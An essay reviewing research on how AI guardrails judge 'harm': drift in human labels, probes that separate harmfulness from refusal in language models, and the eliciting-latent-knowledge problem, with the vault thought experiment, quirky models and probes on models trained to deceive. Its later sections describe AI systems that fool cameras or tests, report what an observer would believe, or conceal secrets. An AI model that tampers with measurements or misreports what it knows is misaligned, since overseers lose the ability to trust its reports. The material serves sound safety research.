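When people apply "harmful" more widely, they may have noticed real injuries they used to miss, or the word's meaning may have changed. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes a political dispute over this, in which the left tends to see growing awareness of neglected suffering and the right tends to see over-sensitivity.

Independent measurements can sometimes show whether people who apply a concept more broadly have discovered something. Levari and colleagues knew the exact colour of each dot in their experiment, so they could tell that participants had not discovered blue dots they had previously missed. Doctors now worry about much lower levels of lead in the blood than they did in the 1960s, and this change did come from a discovery, because researchers found damage at those levels. In Levari's ethics study, by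 contrast, the only standard was the average rating that other people had given each proposal.

Verdicts alone don't show which of the two explanations is right. Suppose someone calls an event harmful when its estimated severity exceeds a cut-off of 5, and initially puts workplace shunning at 4. If the same person later calls shunning harmful, the estimate may have risen to 6 after new evidence, or the cut-off may have fallen to 3. Either way, the recorded verdict changes from "not harmful" to "harmful". Both are changes in p(y|X), and a dataset of verdicts contains only X and y. More verdicts give at most a hint. If every mild case becomes "harmful" at once, a lower cut-off is more likely than a separate discovery about each case.

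Both explanations have support in the case of trauma. The current DSM limits trauma to events that involve actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* cites research that links other experiences, such as long-lasting mistreatment by people close to the victim, with significant psychological harm, which suggests that the narrow definition excludes some real trauma. But *Does the Wide Reach of the “Trauma-informed” Model Exceed its Narrow Grasp?* argues that the word now has two senses, a narrow clinical one and a broad moral and political one.

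Health outcomes can help separate the explanations. Researchers could compare people who experienced an event the word only recently came to cover with similar people who did not, using measures that don't depend on the disputed word, such as hospital admissions. Records from before the word's meaning widened would be especially useful. If employees whose colleagues shunned them in 1975 fell ill more often than similar employees, shunning was harmful before anyone called it bullying.

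More recent records are harder to interpret because a change in usage can itself affect health. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes the hypothesis that people suffer more from adversity when they learn to see it as a sign of mental illness. If so, the wider concept would help cause the distress that seems to justify it. *A new paradigm for defining trauma* calls for research that uses biological markers as well as self-reports. Such markers would depend less on how people describe their experience, though distress caused by a new belief could still affect the body.

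Testimony is also most informative when it predates the change in usage. Kitsik points out that people could describe unwanted advances on the street without the term "sexual harassment", so old letters and complaints may record the injury in other words. Later regret is also evidence. If patients who accepted a treatment learn its full effects and wish they had refused, they probably overlooked a real harm, although new vocabulary can influence regret too.

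How serious an injury must be to count as "harm" remains a choice about values, which this evidence does not settle. But designers can use the evidence to check whether a wider concept of harm detects more injuries or has changed in meaning. If they fixed the model's concept as of some date, they would exclude both new discoveries and changes of meaning.

### Whether current models follow majority opinion

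General-purpose models learn from facts and arguments as well as verdicts, so they may follow opinion less closely than Delphi does. The most useful tests of this involve subjects on which popular opinion is biased. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and large language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. This suggests that the models have absorbed a common attitude, though the finding is about blame rather than the probability of injury.

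However, models reproduce a population's opinions imperfectly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to match human preferences show far less conceptual diversity than people do. It also cites a finding that language models have a covert prejudice against speakers of African American English that is stronger than any human stereotype researchers have measured experimentally. Asking a model the same harm query 100 times would therefore probably produce less disagreement than asking 100 people, but the agreement would not show that the answer is right.

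Designers can at least find out when a model's judgements change. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having an AI judge periodically rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items and labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. The water utility could keep a set of old proposals and repeat the harm query for each one after every update to the predictive model. If the estimate for one proposal rose from 2% to 20%, the designers would know that the model had changed, but they would need evidence about the customers' health to know whether it had improved.

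## How language models represent harmfulness internally

Testing a model on a fixed set of old proposals can show that its judgements have changed, but not what those judgements depend on. Designers who leave "harm" undefined in a query assume that the model has a concept of harm stable enough to apply to new cases. Researchers have looked for such a concept in the numbers a language model computes as it reads a request. Several groups have found a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but they disagree about what the pattern represents.

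### Probes and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 28 layers, and each list has 3,584 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists as input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and returns "harmful" if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights and the threshold to labelled examples without changing the language model.

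A concept direction is a vector whose strength in the activations follows some property of the input. The usual way to find one for harmfulness is to average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A new request with activations x then gets the score x · v, which should be higher for more harmful requests. Researchers can also add v to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether its answer changes. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, and steering can show that this information affects what the model does.

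The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups. For example, a model might have only two activations, one that rises with harmfulness and one that rises when a request ends in a full stop. If harmful examples average (3, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1), then v is (2, 3), which gives punctuation more weight than harm. A harmless request with a full stop, at (1, 4), scores 14, while a harmful one without, at (3, 1), scores 9. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found this flaw in two standard datasets. The harmful requests in AdvBench all end in a full stop, and the ordinary instructions in Alpaca mostly don't.

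### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Refusal is a more serious confound than punctuation. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a direction fitted to harmful and harmless requests might represent "I should refuse this" rather than "this is harmful". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

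*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines models' activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests they had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. The activations for an accepted harmful request were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The activations thus seemed to group by harmfulness at the earlier position and by the model's decision at the later one. The paper acknowledges that the later grouping could also occur because the model had misjudged how harmful these requests were.

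The researchers therefore used steering, with a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the request and a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone.

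Zhao and colleagues then followed each request with a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to reply "Certainly" if the answer was yes and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" here means the request is harmless. The refusal direction evidently makes refusal words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

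This test allows only two replies. When asked about this in the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers said that without the instruction to choose between the two, a model steered towards refusal may decline to answer or may still say something like "No". They accepted that the refusal direction might produce the wording of a refusal without representing a general concept of declining. It is therefore somewhat unclear what that direction represents. There is less doubt about the harmfulness direction, because steering with it changed the model's stated judgement.

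Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of the harmful group or the harmless one. Its accuracy with Qwen2 was 75% on harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal changed little after further training taught the models to accept harmful requests. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests remained as easy to detect after models were altered to no longer refuse. *HARC* (2026), a later project on safety training, extracts the same two directions from newer Llama and Qwen models.

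Reading a concept of harm out of a model requires separating harmfulness from refusal. Refusal reflects what a developer trained a chatbot to decline, which can include things that are embarrassing or illegal but injure nobody. A guardrail that relied on the refusal direction would repeat the model's needless refusals and miss the harmful requests it accepts. It would also assess the water utility's proposals poorly, since developers rarely train chatbots to refuse a change in water treatment.

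### Why probes fail on unfamiliar requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the main evidence against the idea that probes find a concept of harm. The researchers trained probes for seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, then tested it on collections not used in its training. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and training sets. The last two rows come from separate probes on three of the models.

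| Test material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New examples from the training collections | 99–100% |
| Harmless requests from an unseen collection (Dolly) | 79–95% |
| Harmful requests from an unseen collection (HarmBench) | 0–31% |
| Harmful requests from an unseen collection (AdvBench) | 0–43% |
| Harmless rewrites of harmful requests | 8–37% |
| The same harmless rewrites in a different style | 83–100% |

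GPT-4o rewrote each dangerous request to be harmless but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these harmless questions as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the questions, the probes accepted most of them, which suggests that the original phrasing had triggered the flags. Alarming words also caused false alarms. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of requests.

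As a further control, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy was usually above 95% on the training collections, so a probe's high accuracy on those collections isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. Probes on larger models or earlier layers did no better on the unseen collections.

The accuracy figures exaggerate the failure in one respect. Random guessing would classify about half of the HarmBench requests correctly, so a probe that classifies none of them correctly has not lost all its information. Each unseen collection contains only harmful or only harmless requests, and a probe can fail on every request in a harmful collection because all its scores have shifted below the threshold. Harmful requests might still score higher than harmless ones, and moving the threshold would then recover some of the accuracy.

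When Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether requests were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection tested. The limitation seems to lie in the probes rather than in what the models can distinguish. But this comparison used only the standard collections, not the harmless rewrites, so the models may also have benefited from telltale wording.

### How the two results fit together

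The two 2025 papers mostly measure different things. Zhao and colleagues show that a model's activations contain something that affects its judgement of harm. Wang and colleagues show that a probe trained on the standard datasets may detect something other than harmfulness, because phrasing and vocabulary distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones just as well.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this explanation with pairs of requests on the same topic. For example, adapting a malicious program for an attack and analysing it during an authorised investigation involve much the same vocabulary. Schwarz fitted directions for five models to AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to 70 such pairs. He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better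 than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

Classifiers based on the model's activations had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on standard collections of requests, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the threshold that had worked on the standard collections was far too low for the pairs. It caught at least 94% of the harmful requests and also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Classifiers based only on wording fell further, to an AUROC of about 0.55, so the activations carried some information about harm that the vocabulary of the standard collections did not.

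Better training examples recovered most of the loss. Probes trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on unseen pairs, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. These results are not conclusive, because a classifier trained on the wording of the same pairs reached about 0.95. Language models wrote the pairs, and the harmless versions may share phrases that identify them as harmless.

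Probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need far less computation than asking a second model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and training them on long inputs took more than ten times the computing resources. An agent's guardrail would often have to process long inputs, since the context can include everything the agent has done so far.

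### Transfer to other languages

Language models' internal concept of harm seems to carry over between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little text online, such as Khmer and Yoruba. Yet a harmfulness direction from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the less-used ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. Harmful requests in those languages just scored lower overall, and one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

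Aziz and colleagues used clearly harmless requests for comparison. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They trained probes in English and applied them to nine other languages. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B include these:

| Language | AUROC, ordinary harmless requests | AUROC, look-alike harmless requests |
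|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. Poor translation probably explains part of the fall in AUROC for Amharic, which had the worst translations. It doesn't explain the fall for Telugu. The Telugu translations were about as good as the Vietnamese ones, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Splitting words into many tokens may also weaken the signal, but Hindi words are split this way too, and AUROC fell much less in Hindi.

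The best layer for the probe also depended on the comparison. In Qwen, it was layer 13 for ordinary harmless requests and layer 23 for look-alikes, which fits the idea that surface cues are available early and meaning takes more computation. These models seem to represent a distinction between harmful and harmless requests in English, French and Spanish, even when the wording is similar. There is little sign of this in Amharic. Larger models trained on more Amharic may well do better, but their designers would need look-alike requests in that language to find out.

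### One concept or several

Even in English, there may be no single "harm" direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions for 12 small models using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, with an average AUROC of 0.982. Models without safety training did almost as well as those with it, so ordinary text seems to be enough for a model to learn the distinction. But two ways of reading the same layer, one covering all the words of the request and the other only the end of the prompt, gave directions about 73° apart, even though both separated harmful from harmless requests well.

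Zhao and colleagues would say that the direction at the end of the prompt represents refusal, which may explain much of the angle between the two directions. That makes the result more troubling for anyone fitting a probe, because Llorente-Saguer used the same "harmful" and "harmless" labels for both directions. The labels therefore don't determine which of the model's concepts a direction will capture.

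Training can also move the direction. In three of the four model families Llorente-Saguer studied, a direction from the original model still worked after developers had turned that model into a chatbot. In Gemma 3, the direction rotated by 73°. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the old direction detected 17.5% of harmful requests, while a newly fitted one detected 75.1%. The chatbot could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a guardrail that kept the old direction would have missed most of the harmful ones.

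Different kinds of harm seem to have partly different representations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) studied four models and found that the direction for self-harm rotates substantially between early and late layers. In one model, a version of Gemma, the signal was spread across many directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) derived moral directions from three collections (short stories about good and bad actions, fables, and everyday moral judgements). The cosine similarity with the pooled direction was 0.53 for the fable direction and 0.36 for the everyday one. Fables also differ from everyday statements in style, which may explain part of the gap.

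In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that models produce different kinds of harmful text using a shared mechanism, which is separate from their ability to judge harm. They removed at most about 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen because they helped the model produce one kind of harmful text, such as malicious software. The model then became much worse at producing other kinds, including hate speech, but it could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. The shared mechanism was much more distinct in models with safety training, perhaps because developers teach models to refuse all these kinds of harm together.

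If "harm" covers several concepts inside the model, the answer to a query that doesn't define harm depends on how the model combines them. Averaging them could obscure a serious risk of one kind when the scores for the others are low. Designers could reduce that danger by asking separately about bodily injury, financial loss and so on, which is a step towards a written definition.

### Harm and the label "harmful"

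All of these studies judge a direction by whether it matches labels, so even a direction that predicted human labels perfectly could represent "people would call this harmful" rather than harm itself. The better controls do not remove this limit. Schwarz states that his target is the label of the request as written, not the user's real intent or authorisation, and none of the experiments measured whether anyone was hurt. The steering test has the same ambiguity because its question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", relies on the model's reading of "harm", the term in dispute.

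An experiment could separate the two meanings by using cases where people's labels don't match the actual outcomes. Researchers would first fit a harmfulness direction in the usual way. They would then give the model short reports about invented water additives, each describing a trial and a survey. In the trial, 90 of the people who drank treated water and 10 of those who drank untreated water developed kidney damage, or the reverse. In the survey, 90% of residents call the additive harmful and 10% call it safe, or the reverse. The four versions of each report would contain the same words and numbers in a different order, so a classifier that only counted words would score them identically.

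If the direction represents injury, its score should rise when the trial shows damage, whatever the residents think, but if it represents what people call harmful, the score should follow the survey. The score might well depend on both, and the size of each effect would show how much each matters. Researchers would also have to ask the model which group in the trial fared worse, because the score can't reflect results the model doesn't understand.

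Steering would provide a second check. Researchers could add the direction to the model's activations, then ask the model whether the additive will damage people's kidneys and whether residents will object to it. If the direction represents injury, adding it should mainly change the answer about kidneys.

These reports state the injury openly, so a direction for "what an informed reader would call harmful" would also pass. Ruling that out is part of the general problem of extracting what a model knows. As with the kidney additive, researchers would need a model trained only on text written before a certain date. They could fit the direction to hazards known by then and apply it to substances that experts of the time considered safe, only some of which later proved dangerous. If the dangerous ones scored higher than the rest, the direction would contain information about injury that labels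 from the period could not have supplied. If they didn't, the model might still have a concept of injury but have lacked the evidence to apply it.

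## The vault problem: a model that reports what an observer would believe

A model can have a sound concept of injury and enough evidence to apply it, and still answer a question about harm wrongly. If its training rewarded the answers people considered correct, it may have learned to answer as a person would, mistakes included. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which it calls ELK. The knowledge is latent in that the model uses it to make predictions but doesn't state it. The paper explains the problem with a thought experiment about a diamond.

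### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate. The system contains a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show next, given recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to those forecasts.

Some of the actions it finds may only look good, such as letting a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The forecast footage then shows a diamond on its pedestal, and the owner approves. But the predictor could only forecast that footage correctly by accounting for the swap or the picture, so information about the theft must be somewhere in its calculations.

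To extract this information, the designers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't be sure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

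| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | No | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so training gives them the same score, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. Only the last row would separate them, but people can't label it correctly. They would answer "yes" and reward the simulator.

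### Why training may favour the simulator

Labelling mistakes give the simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match every label, while the translator matches only 99%. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. If the graders make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any model that always earns the best possible grade must be a simulator. Training can still produce a simulator if the graders would make mistakes only on cases outside the training set, provided that the training method does not favour some models over others that perform equally well.

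The second result shows only that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour one reporter over the other. Designers could favour the simpler reporter, for instance, but this could select the simulator once the predictor is large enough. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which makes it complex even when the predictor is small. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, whereas translation can become more complicated. If a predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, the translator needs a long procedure to get from atoms to diamonds.

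Favouring the faster reporter has a similar weakness, although the translator can save time by reusing the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some well-chosen training set would make this saving large enough to favour the translator.

Better training data also helps only up to a point. Someone could devise a trick that fools other people and then label the result correctly, because they know what happened. These examples rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could help people recognise more tricks, but the system guarding the diamond might still exploit physics that nobody understands.

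*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. This relies on the model to extrapolate correctly from imperfect evaluators to a perfect one, and it might instead give the answer that a very well-informed person would accept.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden difference between the worlds.

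Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails. This is a much stricter standard than engineers usually apply, so these failures may be rare in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

### An injury that no observer would notice

The water utility's kidney-damaging additive can take the place of the stolen diamond. Suppose the predictor forecasts the utility's records, including demand for water. Damaged kidneys make people thirsty, so demand will rise slowly over several years. The predictor represents the damage because doing so improves its forecast. An analyst who saw the same records would blame the rise on warm summers.

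If the guardrail uses a direct translator to estimate how likely the additive is to injure customers, it gets 30% and blocks the change. If it uses a human simulator, it gets 1%, the estimate the analyst would give, and allows the change.

A model whose concept of harm follows what people call harmful would also answer 1%, but it would be answering a question about what people will say. The simulator can apply the right meaning of "injure" and still report only what an observer would believe about injuries. Clearer wording may correct a wrong concept, but it doesn't turn a simulator into a translator.

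### Whether a written definition escapes the problem

"The diamond is in the vault" is a precise claim. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question with a plain answer and set aside borderline cases and philosophical puzzles. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question refers unambiguously to one fact, and that the model and its developers use the same variables to describe the world. Their theorem therefore applies even if the developers have written a perfect definition of harm. Replacing "harm" with "the loss of a tenth of a customer's kidney function" makes the question clearer but adds no incentive to answer honestly.

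The designers could instead define harm by a measurement, such as "a routine blood test shows reduced kidney function". The predictor can then forecast the test result, and past results provide many reliable training labels. But an agent can satisfy this definition by changing the measurement, just as the system guarding the diamond can put a picture in front of the camera. The utility's agent might propose a cheaper laboratory whose test misses early damage, or a new schedule that tests fewer customers.

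More instruments would make tampering harder, especially if they monitored one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan could fool all the instruments at once, and the owner would have to keep adding more to stay ahead of a system meant to protect the diamond.

If the definition refers to the kidneys themselves, whether or not anyone tests them, tampering with a test no longer satisfies it. But the guardrail then needs a reporter again to translate the predictor's internal information into an answer. A written definition can refer to harm that occurred or to harm that somebody recorded, and neither choice avoids the vault problem. The difference also matters when harm is a variable in a Bayesian model.

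A definition in terms of facts is still easier to check than an undefined word. The utility could pay for thorough examinations of a few hundred customers and compare the results with the guardrail's forecasts. These examinations would catch a simulator that copies an analyst reading routine records, but not one that copies the examiners.

### Quirky language models

To test whether knowledge can be extracted from a model, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives a different one, and they need to know the right answer themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. On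 addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations from only the prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. In the training prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one, much as a reporter could become a translator or a simulator.

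Most probes followed the correct answer. The best kind recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and one trained on correct labels. Mallen and colleagues then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, which is closer to the vault problem, where people can label only the easy cases. The best kind recovered 75% of the gap in this test, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels.

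Probes on the middle layers generally tracked the truth, but some probes on later layers switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that worked well on Alice's questions, a rule that requires no labels for Bob's. Results also varied by subject. On the harder questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but only 40% for science questions.

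A guardrail might not need to extract the right answer if it can detect that the model produced its answer in an unusual way. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests this way of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version that recorded the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A guardrail could block any action that such a detector flagged, without knowing what was wrong.

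Quirky models are probably easier to read than a model that learned to simulate people from the start. They had learned the relevant facts before the researchers trained them to make mistakes, and Alice's questions kept those facts in use. Most of the models were also trained with a method that changes few parameters. When the researchers retrained all the parameters instead, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69% in a matched comparison. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, the experiments did not test whether these methods can recover knowledge that people lack.

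### Later tests of hidden knowledge

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail when its training examples don't separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. The table shows how well probes on the final layer identified the true bit when the model answered a rival. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked nearly every pair of cases backwards.

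| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe trained on allies only | AUROC, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gave every rival the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three models, the probe trained on allies had evidently learned something closer to "the answer to give" than "the true bit". The true bit was still present, since the probe trained on both kinds of case found it. Earlier layers were more reliable, as in the quirky models, and the probe trained only on allies could also reach 1.000 there.

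The improvement may partly come from the larger training set, because the probes trained on both had about twice as many examples. The task is also simple, since the prompt states the secret and the probe may just be reading a stored copy. But the remedy is hard to apply to the vault because it requires labelled examples in which the model's answer is false and somebody knows the truth. Those examples are missing from the last row of the diamond table.

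Other people's beliefs can also mislead these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use labels only for easy questions, or no labels at all. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, most methods classified the statements by political leaning instead.

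Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. The methods were about as confident about the values as about the maths, whereas an ideal method would be confident only about the maths. They may have the same problem with "harm", which combines a factual claim about what will happen with a judgement about whether it matters. A guardrail that blocks only when its model's confidence is low could miss a disputed value judgement that the model is highly confident about. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

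Evidence is mixed on whether models have a general representation of truth that a translator could use. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to detect correct answers on one task usually fail on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well between five types of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so a general representation may exist that probes trained on narrow data fail to find.

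*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for the vault problem. A probe for what people in a historical era believed was almost at right angles to a probe for truth, which suggests that the model represents common belief and truth separately. However, the truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

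Researchers are also building harder test cases. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) released three families of models that conceal information, such as a secret word or the user's gender. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that extracting a secret from a model where this is easy is little evidence that the method would work on a more capable model. The test model must also retain the knowledge, because otherwise a failure to extract it isn't evidence against the method.

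### Bengio's reply: act only on confident answers

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a guardrail can be safe even if its model doesn't output everything it has learned. He would train the model on statements whose truth is certain, such as proved theorems and statements that somebody wrote a particular text. The model then works as a three-way classifier, where a probability close to 1 means "true", one close to 0 means "false", and anything between means "unknown".

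Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, this classifier learns to recognise what follows from the statements in its training data. It may generalise narrowly and confirm only what people could deduce, or it may go further. In the worst case it answers "unknown" to a question it could have settled, but its confident answers can still be trusted, and a guardrail that blocks whenever the answer is "unknown" stays safe.

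Confirming only what people can prove would help in the vault. The human simulator is dangerous because it outputs "yes" whenever the footage would convince a person. But convincing footage doesn't prove that the diamond is there, so a model that confirmed only provable claims would output "unknown", and the guardrail would block the plan.

Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio has the model evaluate a statement about the probability of harm. The statement "the additive will harm customers" may have a probability of 30%, but "given the data, the probability that it will harm customers is below 5%" is either true or false, because the data and the model's starting assumptions determine the posterior probability. The guardrail allows the action only if the model outputs "true" with high confidence.

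Bengio and colleagues made the argument more formal in 2026. Write Q for the model's estimate and P for the exact posterior, and choose a small margin ρ. A failure of "epistemic caution" is a query where

Q < ρ/2 but P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 but P < 1 − ρ.

With ρ at 10%, the model fails if it puts the probability of harm below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, such failures become vanishingly rare among the queries the model meets in use. The proof assumes that the model's estimates converge to the posterior on those queries, and that convergence is most of what the designers would want to establish.

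Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, some queries may still produce overconfident answers. An agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve may find those queries. The result also compares the model with the posterior, not with the world. If the data contain too little evidence about a poison, the posterior can be too low. Bengio and colleagues also accept that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the model's hidden layers might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

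A guardrail that blocks under uncertainty may also block too much. If the model answered "unknown" to every question, it would never mislead anyone, but the guardrail would block every action. The argument shows that confident answers can be trusted, but not that there will be enough of them to be useful.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Suppose every statement labelled "true" in training is true and is also one that careful people would regard as certain. A model could learn either property, and the two differ when careful people are certain of something false. Bengio's method aims at a Bayesian posterior, which favours hypotheses that explain the data well. His argument therefore depends on truth explaining the data better than careful human belief does. This is plausible for many ordinary facts but harder to check where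 everyone is mistaken.

### When a confident and honest answer is wrong

Suppose the model overcomes these difficulties and reports its posterior exactly, but has learned that "harm" means "what people call harm". When asked whether the probability that the kidney additive will harm customers is below 5%, the model confidently answers "true" because it predicts that nobody will call the additive harmful. The guardrail then allows the additive.

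The answer is honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, since it reports what the model considers most probable about a variable, but the designers had a different variable in mind. Blocking when the model is uncertain doesn't help, because the model isn't uncertain here. Further training towards the same posterior would make the estimate more accurate, but it would still be an estimate of what people will say.

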